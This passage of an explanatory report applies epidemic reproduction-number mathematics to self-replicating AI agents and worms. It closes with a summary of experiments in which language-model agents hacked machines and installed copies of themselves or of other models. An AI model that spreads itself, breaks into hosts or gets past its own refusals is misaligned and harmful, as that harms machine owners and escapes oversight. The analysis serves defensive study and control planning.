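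Even specialists sometimes swap the indices. Watmough's lecture slides *The Basic Reproduction Number* (2021) describe the entry in row i and column j of F as new infections in stage j caused by a host in stage i, but his worked matrices and his definition of K use the opposite order. *Reservoir* avoids the ambiguity by labelling its indices "(destination, source)". The best test is to pick one source, work out by hand the total infections it causes, and compare that with its column total.

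Counting a change of state as a new infection does alter R0. Van den Driessche and Watmough illustrate this with a tuberculosis model in which patients whose treatment fails return to the latent stage. The equivalent for the worm would be a failed clean-up that sends an active machine back to set-up. If this happens at a rate of 0.05 per day, on top of the successful clean-ups, the possible ways of dividing the rates between F and V give these results:

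| Events counted as new infections | Dominant eigenvalue | Same, with the infection rate doubled |
|---|---|---|
| Infections of other machines | 1.15 | 2.31 |
| Those and failed clean-ups | 1.11 | 1.94 |
| Those, failed clean-ups and completed set-ups | 1.05 | 1.39 |

Only the first row is correct, because a failed clean-up infects no new machine. All three values are above 1, and Van den Driessche and Watmough show that such alternatives always fall on the same side of the threshold, so checking whether the outbreak grows can miss the error. A better test, shown in the last column, is to double every rate of new infection. This doubles every entry of K, so R0 must double too, and it does so only in the first row.

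*Navigating Epidemic Mathematics* (2025) puts the rate at which people progress from exposed to infectious in its matrix of transmissions. The dominant eigenvalue of the resulting matrix is therefore the square root of the expected number of new cases per case. The paper reports R0 without the square root, which is correct for the model but does not follow from the matrices given. A square root can also arise legitimately when infection alternates between two kinds of host, although modellers disagree about whether to call the result R0.

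The equations alone don't determine which events belong in F. Diekmann and colleagues note that many splits satisfy the mathematical conditions, and that each gives a reproduction number for the events it counts. *Algorithmic approach for an unique definition of the next generation matrix* (2023) proposes a fixed rule for choosing the new infections once the modeller has named the infected states. This would make results easier to compare, but the modeller still has to decide what counts as infected. That decision is fairly simple for hosts that carry working copies, since an event belongs in F if it puts a working copy on a host that had none.

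Using daily rates in place of lifetime totals can give a plausible but wrong value for R0. In the four-type example, the dominant eigenvalue of F is about 0.12 infections per day, which an analyst might misread as an R0 far below the threshold. The same rates give 0.85 per week or 3.6 per 30-day month, but R0 has no units, so it can't depend on the unit of time. Multiplying all of F by one average lifetime corrects the units but still gives the wrong answer. With the plain average of 22.5 days, the result is about 2.7, because the calculation treats short-lived cloud accounts as lasting more than four times their real lifetime.

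Sign errors are the easiest to spot because neither V⁻¹ nor K can have a negative entry in a correctly specified model. The 2010 recipe uses a transition matrix equal to −V, so its formula for the large-domain matrix begins with a minus sign. Someone who takes the matrix from one paper and the formula from another gets negative numbers of infections. If someone enters the −0.5 in the worm's V as 0.5, the inverse contains −8.33 days of active infection.

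## Choosing between rival definitions of R0

Two modellers can correctly derive different values of R0 from the same equations. For a disease that alternates between two kinds of host, one value is often the square of the other, because one modeller counts a single step of transmission and the other counts the full cycle. Values can also differ because modellers choose different events to count as new infections. All legitimate versions of R0 fall on the same side of 1, so any of them can be used to determine whether a small introduction can spread. But the amount of control needed to stop the spread can seem very different depending on which version is used.

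### One step or the whole cycle

Suppose that each infected person infects 10 mosquitoes, each infected mosquito infects 0.4 people, and neither infects its own kind. With people first, the matrix is

K = [0 0.4; 10 0].

The next-generation matrix has eigenvalues 2 and −2, so R0 is 2 per generation. But one infected person leads to 10 × 0.4 = 4 infected people by way of mosquitoes, so the value per cycle is 4. The two numbers describe the same growth because each cycle takes two generations, and 2 × 2 = 4.

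Both conventions appear in print, even for the same disease. For African trypanosomiasis (sleeping sickness), which tsetse flies carry, *Implications of Heterogeneous Biting Exposure and Animal Hosts on Trypanosomiasis brucei gambiense* squares the dominant eigenvalue to count transmission from host to fly to host, while *Mathematical Modelling of Human African Trypanosomiasis Using Control Measures* leaves it as a square root. Dengue models differ in the same way. *Day-to-Day Population Movement and the Management of Dengue Epidemics* calls the squared value conventional, but *Neural parameter calibration for dengue outbreak forecasting* keeps the root on the grounds that the infection needs one generation in mosquitoes and one in people.

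The choice matters most when someone turns R0 into a target for control. The usual rule is that transmission must fall by a fraction 1 − 1/R0, which is 50 per cent for an R0 of 2 and 75 per cent for an R0 of 4. Both answers are correct, but they refer to different measures:

| Control | Mosquitoes per person | People per mosquito | R0 per generation | R0 per cycle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 0.4 | 2 | 4 |
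| Halve both routes | 5 | 0.2 | 1 | 1 |
| Cut one route by 75 per cent | 10 | 0.1 | 1 | 1 |
| Halve one route only | 10 | 0.2 | 1.41 | 2 |

Halving the number of bites halves transmission along both routes, because a mosquito has to bite once to catch the infection and again to pass it on. A vaccine for people acts only on the route from mosquitoes to people, so it would have to protect 75 per cent of people to stop the spread. If a health ministry took the R0 of 2 from a paper and vaccinated half the population, the disease would keep spreading.

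The main argument for the cycle value is that it counts something recognizable. Roberts (2007), in *The pluses and minuses of R0*, calls it strange to average people and mosquitoes, though he accepts the result as a valid threshold. *Two-Host, Two-Vector Basic Reproduction Ratio (R0) for Bluetongue*, on a livestock virus that midges carry, adds that field studies measure transmission from one type of host back to the same type. The root also depends on how many steps the modeller separates. Li, Blakeley and Smith? (2011), in *The Failure of R0* (the question mark is part of the surname), imagine a disease in which one person infects two ticks, each tick infects four animals, and each animal infects three people. One human case leads to 24 new human cases, but the next-generation matrix gives the cube root, about 2.88.

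The argument for the per-generation value is that it works for any matrix. If mosquitoes could also infect one another, some chains from person to person would take two steps and others three or more, so there would be no single cycle length. The dominant eigenvalue would still be well defined. A modeller can also add a host type without inventing a new definition.

*Epidemiology of Model Collapse* (Wang, 2026), which models the contamination of training data by AI-generated text, shows how easily the two definitions can be confused. Contaminated models add synthetic text to data collections, which then contaminate the models trained on them. The baseline parameters imply that one contaminated model contaminates 6 collections and one contaminated collection contaminates about 1.14 models, so R0 is √(6 × 1.14), or 2.62. Wang calls the full cycle from data to models and back to data one "generation",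 but contamination multiplies by about 6.9 over that cycle. To stop the spread by better detection alone, contaminated collections would have to leave circulation 6.9 times as fast, rather than 2.6 times. The scenario is illustrative, and Wang does not claim to have measured R0 for real training data.

### What counts as a new infection

As the example of failed clean-ups showed, the split between F and V can also alter R0. Li and colleagues press the point by adding a rate to an equation and subtracting it again. For the worm with an R0 of 0.15/0.1 = 1.5, adding and subtracting 5 per day leaves the equation unchanged. But if the added 5 goes into F and the subtracted 5 into V, then

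R0 = (0.15 + 5)/(0.1 + 5) ≈ 1.01.

Van den Driessche and Watmough argued that only one split is epidemiologically correct. Li and colleagues reject this because the modeller's judgement would then determine which split is correct.

They are right that the equation cannot determine which R0 is correct, but facts about the worm can. A second worm could spread in the same way but also jump to a fresh machine five times a day, deleting itself from the old one. The number of infected machines would grow exactly as it did for the original worm, but each infected machine would carry a copy for only about a fifth of a day and infect 1.01 others in that time. The correct R0 is therefore 1.01 for the jumping worm and 1.5 for the original.

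Cushing and Diekmann (2016), in *The many guises of R0*, give the fullest defence of this kind of variety. They cite Roberts, as well as Li and colleagues, but do not answer them point by point. Their simplest example is a cell that divides with probability p and otherwise dies. If both resulting cells count as newborn, R0 is 2p. If one of them counts as the mother, who may divide again, R0 is p/(1 − p). With p = 0.6 the values are 1.2 and 1.5, and each is correct under its own definition of a newborn. The two definitions give the same value only at the threshold, R0 = 1, and in the trivial case where no cell divides.

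Cushing and Diekmann also explain what the different values are good for. If every rate in F is divided by R0, growth stops exactly. R0 is therefore the factor by which the events in F must fall, and it makes sense to choose F according to what one can control. They illustrate this with a disease that people can spread before they have symptoms. Suppose that a person without symptoms infects 0.1 others per day, recovers at a rate of 0.1 and develops symptoms at a rate of 0.1. A person with symptoms infects 0.3 others per day and recovers at a rate of 0.2. These invented rates give two reproduction numbers:

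- Counting every infection, each infected person infects 0.5 others before symptoms and an average of 0.75 afterwards, so R0 is 1.25. Cutting all transmission by 20 per cent would stop the spread.
- Counting only people who develop symptoms, each leads to 1.5 others, some of them through chains of people without symptoms. Cutting transmission from people with symptoms by a third would stop the spread.

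If people without symptoms could sustain the infection by themselves, the second number would not exist, because isolating people with symptoms could not end the infection.

The cycle value for mosquitoes and people arises in the same way. If F contains only infections of people, and V treats infected mosquitoes as a stage in passing the disease from person to person, the result is 4. This equals the type-reproduction number, which was designed for control aimed at one type of host. *Algorithmic approach for an unique definition of the next generation matrix* is stricter and allows V only to move infected hosts between states or remove them. That would rule out this split, because one infected person produces ten infected mosquitoes.

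The best way to start on a biologically meaningful split is to follow Roberts's advice and define R0 in words before translating it into symbols. The definition should name the kind of host that starts the count and the kind of new infection being counted. Each event that begins such an infection then goes into F exactly once, and every other change goes into V. Every term in either matrix should correspond to something that really happens. Cushing and Diekmann give an example of double counting in a plant model that treats both the production of a seed and its later growth into a plant as reproduction. They compare this to counting both the conception and the delivery of a mammal as births.

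Some cases can be classified in more than one way. *The Cohort Net Reproductive Rate* (Coste, Sait and colleagues, 2026) mentions a model of a waterborne disease in which shedding germs into the water can count either as a new infection or as a transfer. An AI agent that published a malicious package in a public software library would pose a similar problem. The package does not run a working copy, so it is not a host by the definition used here, and the machines that later install it count as infections caused by the host that published it.

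### An account that starts a machine

When an AI agent spreads through cloud accounts and machines, the same chain of events can count as one generation or two. If a copy in a cloud account starts an average of three machines, and each machine obtains an average of 0.5 new accounts, then one account leads to an average of 1.5 others.

If the machines are instances inside the account, the whole account counts as one host and R0 is 1.5. If they are home computers or separately rented GPUs, each counts as a separate host and R0 is √1.5, or about 1.22 per generation. The cycle from account to account still multiplies infections by 1.5.

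A provider that can act only on accounts would need to cut the number of machines each account infects by a third to stop the agent spreading. If it calculated the cut from 1.22 instead, it would reduce that number by only 18 per cent. The cycle value would still be 1.22, and the agent would keep spreading.

The four-type example has no fixed cycle, because an infected cloud account infects other accounts directly, through rented GPUs, and through longer chains. The example's R0 of 1.066 is therefore the per-generation value. Squaring it gives the growth over two generations, about 1.14, but not the number of accounts that one account eventually leads to.

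### How far the criticisms reach

Roberts examines three claims that modellers often make about R0: an infection can persist only if R0 is above 1, R0 measures the effort needed to eliminate it, and pathogens evolve to maximize R0. All three hold in simple models, but he finds exceptions to each.

One reason an infection can persist with R0 below 1 is that hosts become easier to infect after they recover. With the rates Roberts uses, this requires recovered hosts to be more than 1.4 times as susceptible as hosts that were never infected. The infection then jumps to a high level as R0 rises slowly past 1. The jump leaves many recovered hosts to reinfect, so the infection disappears only when R0 has fallen some way below 1. A machine could plausibly become easier to infect after cleaning if its owner removed an agent but left a stolen password in use. The next-generation matrix would not capture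 this effect because it describes spread while infections are rare, when almost no machines have been cleaned.

R0 does not reliably measure the effort needed to control an infection when control affects some types of host more than others. It can also be a poor guide to evolution when the infection changes the size of the host population, because the variant that arrives first may then keep out a rival with a higher R0. Roberts still considers R0 the most useful single quantity to calculate for an infectious disease.

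Li and colleagues are harsher, arguing that R0 is meaningless unless it comes with the method of calculation, the model's assumptions and evidence that it is a threshold. They derive several expressions from one malaria model, all with a threshold at 1, which is reached when the product of the two transmission rates equals the product of the two removal rates. The table gives the values of four of these expressions for invented products of 0.04 and 0.01, which make the cycle value 4 as before.

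| Expression | Rates per day | Same rates per week |
|---|---|---|
| Square root of the ratio | 2 | 2 |
| Ratio | 4 | 4 |
| Ratio after adding 9 to each product | 1.003 | 1.15 |
| Exponential of the difference | 1.03 | 4.35 |

The last two change with the unit of time, so they cannot be numbers of infections. That leaves the per-generation and per-cycle values, which both count infections. Li and colleagues are still right that a threshold at 1 does not prove an expression is R0.

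Breban, Vardavas and Blower (2007), in *Theory versus Data*, simulate individual infections in a way that reproduces the case numbers of a standard population model, and find that the average number of secondary infections need not be a threshold. According to Li and colleagues, they calculate that average from the network of who infected whom after the outbreak has run for a long time, so it can differ from the average at the start. This is a reason for caution when calculating R0 from contact tracing, but it does not undermine the threshold for the dominant eigenvalue.

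R0 is also a poor predictor of the damage from a particular outbreak. Li and colleagues cite a study of the 2001 foot-and-mouth epidemic in Britain in which R0 explained only 29.3 per cent of the standard deviation in epidemic impact. Even at the highest plausible values of R0, only about half of the simulated introductions caused an epidemic. This is a reason to report R0 alongside other measures, such as the growth rate and the probability that an introduction dies out.

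### Growth per generation and growth per day

Unlike R0, the daily growth rate, r, doesn't depend on how the modeller splits the equations into F and V. It is the dominant eigenvalue of F − V, and reclassifying an event changes F and V by the same amount, so F − V stays the same. The worm that jumps and the one that stays both grow by 5 per cent per day. In Wang's baseline scenario, contamination doubles about every four months, whether one reports R0 as 2.62 or 6.9.

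In the four-type example, infections take 207 days to double, partly because R0 is close to 1 and partly because consumer machines take so long to infect others. If consumer machines infected others ten times as fast but stayed infected for five days instead of fifty, K would stay the same and R0 would still be 1.066, but infections would double in about 80 days.

The timing of infections matters as well as the average delay. Öcal and Stumpf (2025), in *The two-clock problem in population dynamics*, study the general relation between growth per generation and growth per unit of time. In the simplest case it is the Euler–Lotka equation,

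R0 × (average of exp(−rτ)) = 1,

where τ is the time from a host's own infection to an infection it causes. For the worm with an R0 of 1.5 and constant rates, τ averages ten days, and the equation gives the 5 per cent daily growth and 14-day doubling time found earlier. If each machine instead caused all its infections exactly ten days after its own, r would be about 0.041 per day and the doubling time 17 days.

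The difference between generations and calendar time also affects measurement, because an investigator may know when an attacker took over an account but not how many generations separate it from the first infection. Coste and colleagues therefore propose a cohort reproduction number, which is the average number of infections caused by hosts that were infected at the same time, once the mix of types has settled. They prove that it has the same threshold as R0. The two numbers are equal if there is only one type at infection, or if every source divides its new infections among the types in the same proportions. Otherwise they can differ slightly. In a two-type example, Coste and colleagues get 1.085 for the cohort number and 1.079 for R0, and in the four-type example the values are about 1.069 and 1.066.

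When data are limited, more of them can also be used to estimate the cohort number than to estimate R0. Coste and colleagues simulated an animal population for 50 years and recorded the offspring of 29,683 individuals. They could use 17,864 of them to estimate the cohort number but only 10,451 to estimate R0, because the members of a late generation are born over many years and some are still alive when the study ends. For an agent, an investigator could follow every host that becomes infected on one day until it stops carrying a working copy, and count the new infections these hosts cause. The count must cover newly infected hosts of every type. Sampling all hosts that carry a working copy on a given day would include too many long-lived consumer machines, the error that earlier gave 0.96 for the four-type example.

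## Estimating who infects whom from limited data

In a real outbreak, investigators usually know how many hosts of each type became infected, but not which hosts infected them. With n host types, they have to estimate the n² entries of the next-generation matrix from n case counts. *Quantifying heterogeneous contact patterns in Japan* describes this mismatch for age groups. In the four-type example, the growth per generation and the settled mix of infections together supply only four numbers for estimating 16 entries. Statisticians call such a problem non-identifiable because many different matrices fit the data equally well, and more data of the same kind would not tell them apart.

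### Two matrices that fit the same counts

Suppose that a worm infects equal numbers of servers and laptops in every generation, and that both numbers grow by 20 per cent per generation. Both of these invented matrices fit:

| New infected hosts | Case A: from one server | Case A: from one laptop | Case B: from one server | Case B: from one laptop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Servers | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
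| Laptops | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| Total | 1.9 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.9 |

In either case, a hundred infected servers and a hundred infected laptops together infect 120 of each, so R0 is 1.2. But servers cause most of the infections in case A, and laptops cause most of them in case B. If defenders halve the infected lifetime of servers, R0 falls to 0.72 in case A and the worm dies out, but it falls only to 1.10 in case B and the worm keeps spreading. If they halve the infected lifetime of laptops instead, the worm dies out in case B and keeps spreading in case A.

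The first few generations can help. If the outbreak began with 100 servers, the next generation would contain 100 servers and 90 laptops in case A, but 30 servers and 20 laptops in case B. However, the mix settles almost immediately (the second generation in case A has 118 servers and 117 laptops), and later counts add no information about the separate entries. To use the early counts, investigators would have to know where the outbreak started and be able to tell its first generations apart.

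### Assumptions that fill the gap

Epidemiologists usually begin with a "who acquires infection from whom" (WAIFW) matrix. Its entry βij is the rate at which one infected host of type j infects each uninfected host of type i. Multiplying βij by the number of type-i hosts and by the mean infected lifetime of a type-j host gives the corresponding entry of K. In the running example, an infected rented GPU infects 0.06 consumer machines per day. If there are a million vulnerable consumer machines, the WAIFW entry is 0.06/1,000,000 = 6 × 10⁻⁸ per day.

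For childhood diseases, the data often come from antibody surveys, which show what share of people at each age have already had the infection. Researchers can use these shares to calculate the force of infection, the rate at which uninfected people of a given age catch the disease. Anderson and May (1985), in *Age-related changes in the rate of disease transmission*, point out that each force of infection is the sum of contributions from all age groups. With ten infectious people in each of two groups, a force of 0.2 could come from a transmission rate per infectious person of 0.02 in the first group and zero in the second, or of 0.01 in both.

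Their remedy is to give many entries the same value, so that an n-by-n matrix contains only n different rates. For measles in England and Wales, they divided the population into five age groups and tried seven such patterns. Four required negative transmission rates, which are impossible. The other three led to nearly the same vaccination target, about 89 per cent of children, compared with 94 per cent in a model that ignored age. This agreement is only partly reassuring, because two of the three patterns were close variants of each other.

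Anderson and May also show how a wrong assumption can change the vaccination target. They imagine a population in which 5 per cent of people are hard to infect at any age. The easily infected people catch the disease in childhood, so uninfected adults are mostly the resistant ones, and the force of infection seems to decline with age. Eradication would require vaccinating about 93 per cent of this population. An analyst who attributed the same antibody data to differences in contact between age groups would calculate a target of 79 per cent.

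Another common assumption is proportionate mixing, in which each type has an activity level that determines both how easily it catches the infection and how easily it passes it on. Suppose a fifth of the machines in the worm example are servers, the rest are laptops, and both stay infected equally long. Because the two types have equal numbers of infections, each server is four times as likely as each laptop to become infected. Under proportionate mixing it must also infect four times as many others, so each server infects 1.92 machines and each laptop 0.48, close to case A. But internet-facing servers may be easy to infect while firewall rules block their outgoing connections, as in case B. Defenders who relied on the assumption would then focus on the wrong type. If the rate instead depends only on the recipient, which is one of Anderson and May's three surviving patterns, the same counts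 imply that each server and each laptop infects 1.2 others.

Preferred mixing adds one parameter, the fraction of each type's infections reserved for its own type, while the rest follow proportionate mixing. With the earlier totals of 2.0 infections per server and 0.6 per laptop, R0 was 1.3 when infections fell equally on the two types and 2.0 when each type infected only its own. Reserving half of the infections gives 1.57. *Assortativity and the Probability of Epidemic Extinction* (Nishiura, Cook and Cowling, 2010) found preferred mixing a good approximation for the 2009 influenza pandemic. Case counts alone aren't enough to estimate the reserved fraction.

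### Measuring contacts

For many years, modellers mostly assumed these patterns instead of measuring them (Mossong, 2026, *On the evolution of the company we keep*). POLYMOD, a European project whose main results Mossong and colleagues published in 2008, measured them on a large scale. Between May 2005 and September 2006, 7,290 people in eight countries each kept a diary of their contacts for one randomly assigned day. According to *Estimating the impact of school closure on social mixing behaviour*, the samples were large and representative, unlike those of most earlier surveys. A contact was either an in-person conversation of at least three words or any physical touch. Participants noted the other person's age and sex, and the place, duration and frequency of the contact. People mixed mostly with others of their own age, especially if they were schoolchildren or young adults.

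Modellers estimate infection rates from contact rates by assuming that infectious contacts are proportional to reported contacts, which *Incorporating social contact data in spatio-temporal models for infectious disease spread* calls the "social contact hypothesis". This gives βij = q × cij, where cij is the measured contact rate and q is a constant for the disease. The survey supplies all n² contact rates, leaving only q to estimate from the antibody data.

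Goeyvaerts, Hens and colleagues (2009), in *Estimating infectious disease parameters from data on social contacts and serological status*, compared this approach with restricted patterns for chickenpox in Belgium, using 2,649 usable blood samples and the contact diaries of 749 people. For three of the six restricted patterns, the data could not determine all the rates. The last column uses the usual rule, 1 − 1/R0, for the share of people to immunize if coverage is equal at all ages.

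| Assumption about who infects whom | Estimated R0 | Share to immunize |
|---|---|---|
| Three restricted patterns | 3.37 to 4.21 | 70 to 76% |
| Proportional to all contacts | 15.69 | 94% |
| Proportional to touch contacts over 15 minutes | 8.68 | 88% |
| Same contacts, with transmission per contact differing by age (three versions) | 4.79 to 8.26 | 79 to 88% |

Every row uses the same blood samples. Long touch contacts fit them better than all contacts do, and the fit improves further if transmission per contact differs by age. But a blood survey shows who caught the disease and contains almost no information about who passed it on, so the three restricted patterns fit equally well, as do the three versions in the last row, even though their values of R0 range from 4.79 to 8.26.

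Contact profiles from POLYMOD are only a proxy for the contacts that spread infection, because nobody knows for certain what kind of contact is enough to transmit one (*Contact Profiles in Eight European Countries and Implications for Modelling the Spread*). A survey is valid for a disease only if its definition of contact matches how the disease spreads, according to the systematic review *Relevance of social contact definitions for use in infectious disease transmission modeling*. Surveys also go out of date. During the COVID-19 pandemic, adults in the United Kingdom reported an average of 3.2 contacts per day and adults in Germany 2.6 (*Social contact patterns during the COVID-19 pandemic in 21 European countries*).

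### Infection trees and genetic data

An infection tree records which host infected which, so it gives the entries of K almost directly. If investigators follow 40 infected servers until removal and trace 36 laptop infections to them, the server-to-laptop entry is 36/40 = 0.9. Even a small tree would distinguish case A from case B. But such trees are hard to get. *A two-stage approach for estimating the parameters of an age-group epidemic model* (2017) notes that very few studies have enough contact-tracing data for reliable estimates.

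Genetic sequences can reveal links that interviews miss, because pathogens from a host and the host that infected it are usually similar. In *Characterizing genetic transmission networks among newly diagnosed HIV-1 infected individuals*, a study of cases in eastern China, students' infections were strongly linked to those of other students. An index of how much links stay within a category, where 1 means that all of them do, was 0.74 for student status but only 0.09 for age group. These links do not show which person infected the other, so they alone cannot separate the server-to-laptop entry from the laptop-to-server entry.

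Geismar, White and colleagues (2024), in *Sorting out assortativity*, worked out how much tree data an analyst needs. Their measure compares infections within a group with the number expected from the group's size. Suppose servers are a fifth of all machines and half of the infections they cause are in other servers. The ratio of infections inside the group to infections outside it is 1, whereas random spread would give 0.2/0.8 = 0.25, so a server is four times as likely to infect a given server as a given laptop.

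Geismar and colleagues tested the measure on a million simulated hospital outbreaks. It became reliable once each group had at least 30 cases before its own peak. Groups that made up less than a tenth of the population were harder to assess. A group that mostly infected itself was easier to detect than one that mostly infected others, with average detection rates of 82 and 55 per cent for strong patterns. These figures are optimistic for real investigations, because the simulations assumed that the tree contained no errors.

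### The equivalent records for computers

Each kind of epidemiological data has a rough equivalent in computing:

| Epidemiological data | Nearest computing record | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Case counts | Suspended accounts, antivirus detections, abuse reports | Shows the infected host but not the source |
| Antibody survey | Search of randomly chosen machines for traces of past infection | Reinstallation may erase the traces |
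| Contact survey | Network traffic, login attempts, orders for machines | Most connections could not transmit the agent |
| Infection tree | Successful logins, downloads and payments that lead from one copy to the next | Records belong to different organizations |
| Genetic data | Inherited differences in the agent's files, settings or keys | Identical copies reveal no ancestry |

If a child talks to an adult, the adult also talks to the child, so Goeyvaerts and colleagues could require the total number of contacts to be equal in both directions. This constraint does not apply to computer connections, because a laptop may open thousands of connections to a server that never opens one to a laptop. The data must therefore include the direction of each connection, which network logs often record.

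Visibility also varies greatly among the four host types in the running example. Cloud and GPU providers can log logins, payments and new rentals in detail, but only for their own services. A cloud provider may see an account connect to a home IP address without learning whether a copy started running there. Owners of consumer machines seldom keep useful logs, and records for decentralized nodes may be scattered among their owners. Consumer machines are among the hardest hosts to observe, although they account for 37 per cent of new infections in the example and 72 per cent of infected hosts on any given day. In a laboratory network, experimenters can record every infection, as in a 33-host test of an AI worm.

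### Carrying the uncertainty through to R0

When the data allow many matrices, a single best estimate of R0 can mislead. The usual remedy has four steps:

1. Draw values for the uncertain quantities, giving more weight to those that fit the data better.
2. Build the matrix and calculate R0.
3. Repeat thousands of times.
4. Report the range of R0 and the share of draws above 1.

Suppose that investigators know that each infected server causes 2.0 infections and each infected laptop 0.6, but not where these fall. Let p be the share of server-caused infections that fall on servers, and q the share of laptop-caused infections that fall on laptops. The matrix is

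K = [2p 0.6(1 − q); 2(1 − p) 0.6q],

and its R0 is above 1 whenever q is less than 1/3 + 4p/3. If p and q are each equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, R0 is above 1 in five sixths of the draws, or 83 per cent.

Suppose that investigators trace 16 infections. Servers caused ten, one of them on a server, and laptops caused six, five of them on laptops. The best estimate is the original server and laptop matrix, with an R0 of 0.8. But if the draws of p and q are weighted by how well they fit the 16 infections, about 17 per cent of the draws still have an R0 above 1. With four times as many traced infections in the same proportions, that share falls below 1 per cent.

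The totals and lifetimes are uncertain too, and analysts should sample them along with the other inputs. Goeyvaerts and colleagues show how omitting a source of uncertainty can narrow an interval. With contact rates fixed at their estimated values, the 95 per cent interval for the R0 of 8.68 was 8.18 to 9.20. The interval widened to 6.89 to 11.34 when they repeatedly resampled both the diaries and the blood samples. *Estimates of the basic reproduction number for rubella using seroprevalence data* draws 1,000 samples for each of 98 antibody studies, but every sample relies on the same assumed mixing pattern, in which one contact ratio is fixed at 0.7. A separate analysis therefore tests less favourable mixing.

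Resampling the data cannot correct a wrong pattern, so Goeyvaerts and colleagues also averaged R0 over seven models, weighted by fit, and got 6.07 with an interval of 4.4 to 351.6. The upper limit was implausibly high because they had no blood samples from people over 40, and because most people catch chickenpox before the age of ten, which leaves few uninfected adults in the data. Adding simulated samples for older people narrowed the interval to 4.7 to 7.5. Because those samples were simulated, the narrower interval indicates how useful real ones could be but is not new evidence about chickenpox.

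The share of draws with R0 above 1 is also not enough to choose between controls. Cases A and B both have an R0 of 1.2, so the share would be 100% for any mixture of the two. An analyst has to apply each control to every draw and report how often it brings R0 below 1.

### Uneven detection and late trees

Better detection in one type can distort both case counts and trees. Suppose case A is true and defenders detect 90 per cent of infected servers but only 30 per cent of infected laptops. They would see three infected servers for every infected laptop, although the real numbers are equal. The counts would still grow by a factor of 1.2 if the detection rates stayed constant. If laptop detection improved during the outbreak, the counts would exaggerate the growth.

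Incomplete detection distorts a tree more, because the tree includes an infection only if investigators detect both the source and the recipient. If detections are independent, each detected server would appear to infect 0.9 servers and 0.27 laptops, and each detected laptop 0.18 servers and 0.09 laptops. The apparent R0 is 0.96, so a spreading worm would seem to be dying out. Dividing each row by the detection rate for the recipient type recovers the true matrix. Defenders could estimate the detection rates by inspecting a random sample of machines, including those that raised no alarm.

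Trees can also mislead if investigators record them after uninfected hosts have become scarce. If half the servers in case A are already infected or immune, the entries in the server row halve. Each infected server then infects 0.5 servers and 0.9 laptops, so servers make up 36 per cent of its infections instead of 53 per cent. The reproduction number is then 0.72, but R0 is still 1.2. In the simulations by Geismar and colleagues, average bias stayed small after the peak, but groups that mostly infected their own members were more prone to this error.

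Starting the analysis too early also makes the estimates unreliable, because there are too few cases. Halfway to a group's peak, the nominal 95 per cent intervals contained the true value only about 73 per cent of the time. Investigators who know the uninfected share of each type can use later data by dividing each row by that share. They should exclude patched machines from the share, since a security update released during an outbreak can remove most of the vulnerable hosts while few are infected.

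## What experiments with AI agents say about the entries

In 2025 and 2026, several groups tasked AI agents with copying themselves, or another model, onto other machines. The laboratory records show which machine infected which, but they leave other parts of the next-generation matrix unknown.

Each entry of K is the product of three quantities: the number of type-i hosts that one type-j host attacks per day, the chance that an attack leaves a working copy behind, and the number of days that the type-j host stays infected. The experiments mostly measured the chance that an attack succeeds. They provide some information about the pace of attacks but none about how long hosts stay infected, because nobody tried to remove the agents.

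### A worm on 33 machines

*AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) provides the fullest record of which host infected which. The researchers released a worm driven by a language model into an isolated network of 33 virtual machines, which imitated office servers, workstations and small connected devices. Five represented hosts with GPUs. Each of the 15 runs started from one additional attacking machine and lasted seven days without human help.

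On average, the worm gained administrator access to 23.1 machines and left a running copy on 20.4 of them, or 62 per cent of the network. The longest chain of copies in a run averaged 5.1 generations and reached seven in two runs.

Most attempts failed. The worm identified the weakness in 82 per cent of attempts but gained administrator access in 44 per cent. Once it had access, it installed a running copy 88 per cent of the time, so about 39 per cent of attempts (0.44 × 0.88) produced a newly infected host. The worm still reached most of the network because other copies kept retrying the difficult machines.

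In these runs, all the reasoning ran on a shared pool of GPUs outside the simulated network, so infecting a GPU host added no computing power. Guan and colleagues separately tested whether the worm could run its own language model on an infected host, in 32 attempts on hosts with real GPUs. The worm set up both the model and a running copy of itself in 22 attempts (68.8 per cent), and a copy that relied on outside reasoning in 30. Because there were so few attempts, the 95 per cent interval for the 68.8 per cent figure is wide, at roughly 51 to 82 per cent.

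The worm began these attempts with administrator passwords, so 68.8 per cent is the chance of success after a break-in. If GPU hosts are as easy to break into as the average machine, about 0.44 × 0.69 = 0.30 of all attempts would produce a GPU host that can run the worm's reasoning itself.

The pace of spread is harder to use. The worm took about five days to reach half the network, and it first spread roughly linearly, at about 3.3 machines per day. A next-generation matrix predicts exponential growth at this stage, because every new copy adds infections of its own. If the total stayed at 3.3 per day, the rate per infected machine fell from 3.3 with one machine infected to about 0.2 with 16. One plausible cause is the fixed pool of GPUs, which could handle about ten simultaneous requests per run, however many copies were running. If so, the pool had the same effect as a sponsor's fixed budget,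 and no single rate per host could go into F.

### Agents that copy a different model

Earlier tests scored the parts of replication separately. In *RepliBench* (2025), Black, Stickland and colleagues tested five models on 86 tasks, such as obtaining resources and installing a model on new computers. They concluded that the models posed no credible threat of self-replication, although the models succeeded at many of the parts.

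Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) at Palisade Research combined the steps in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*. They placed an agent on one machine, next to a deliberately vulnerable web server, and counted a run as successful if a language model on the server began answering requests. The widely reported rise from 6 to 81 per cent compares Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, which succeeded in 2 of 36 runs, with its Claude Opus 4.6, released nine months later, which succeeded in 29 of 36.

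Neither model copied itself. Agents based on Claude have no access to Claude's weights, so they installed Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, an openly available model that succeeded in 19 per cent of its own runs. In a next-generation matrix, hosts controlled by Opus and hosts running Qwen would be separate types. Suppose that each host makes five attempts over its infected lifetime. With Opus hosts first,

K = [0 0; 4.05 0.95].

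R0 is 0.95, the Qwen value. The 81 per cent makes the first generation large but does not affect R0, because no later host runs Opus. If the agents could use stolen accounts to connect every new host to Opus, R0 would be 4.05, at least until Anthropic closed the accounts.

The success rates also leave out runs in which the model refused the task, which makes a large difference for some models:

| Model controlling the attack | Successful runs | Success rate without refusals | Success rate with refusals counted as failures |
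|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 29 | 81% | 72.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 12 | 33% | 15% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 16 | 33% | 27% |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 9 | 19% | 7% |

The lower rates would apply to a replicator whose copies sometimes refuse to continue, and the higher rates to one whose operator had already found instructions that the model doesn't refuse.

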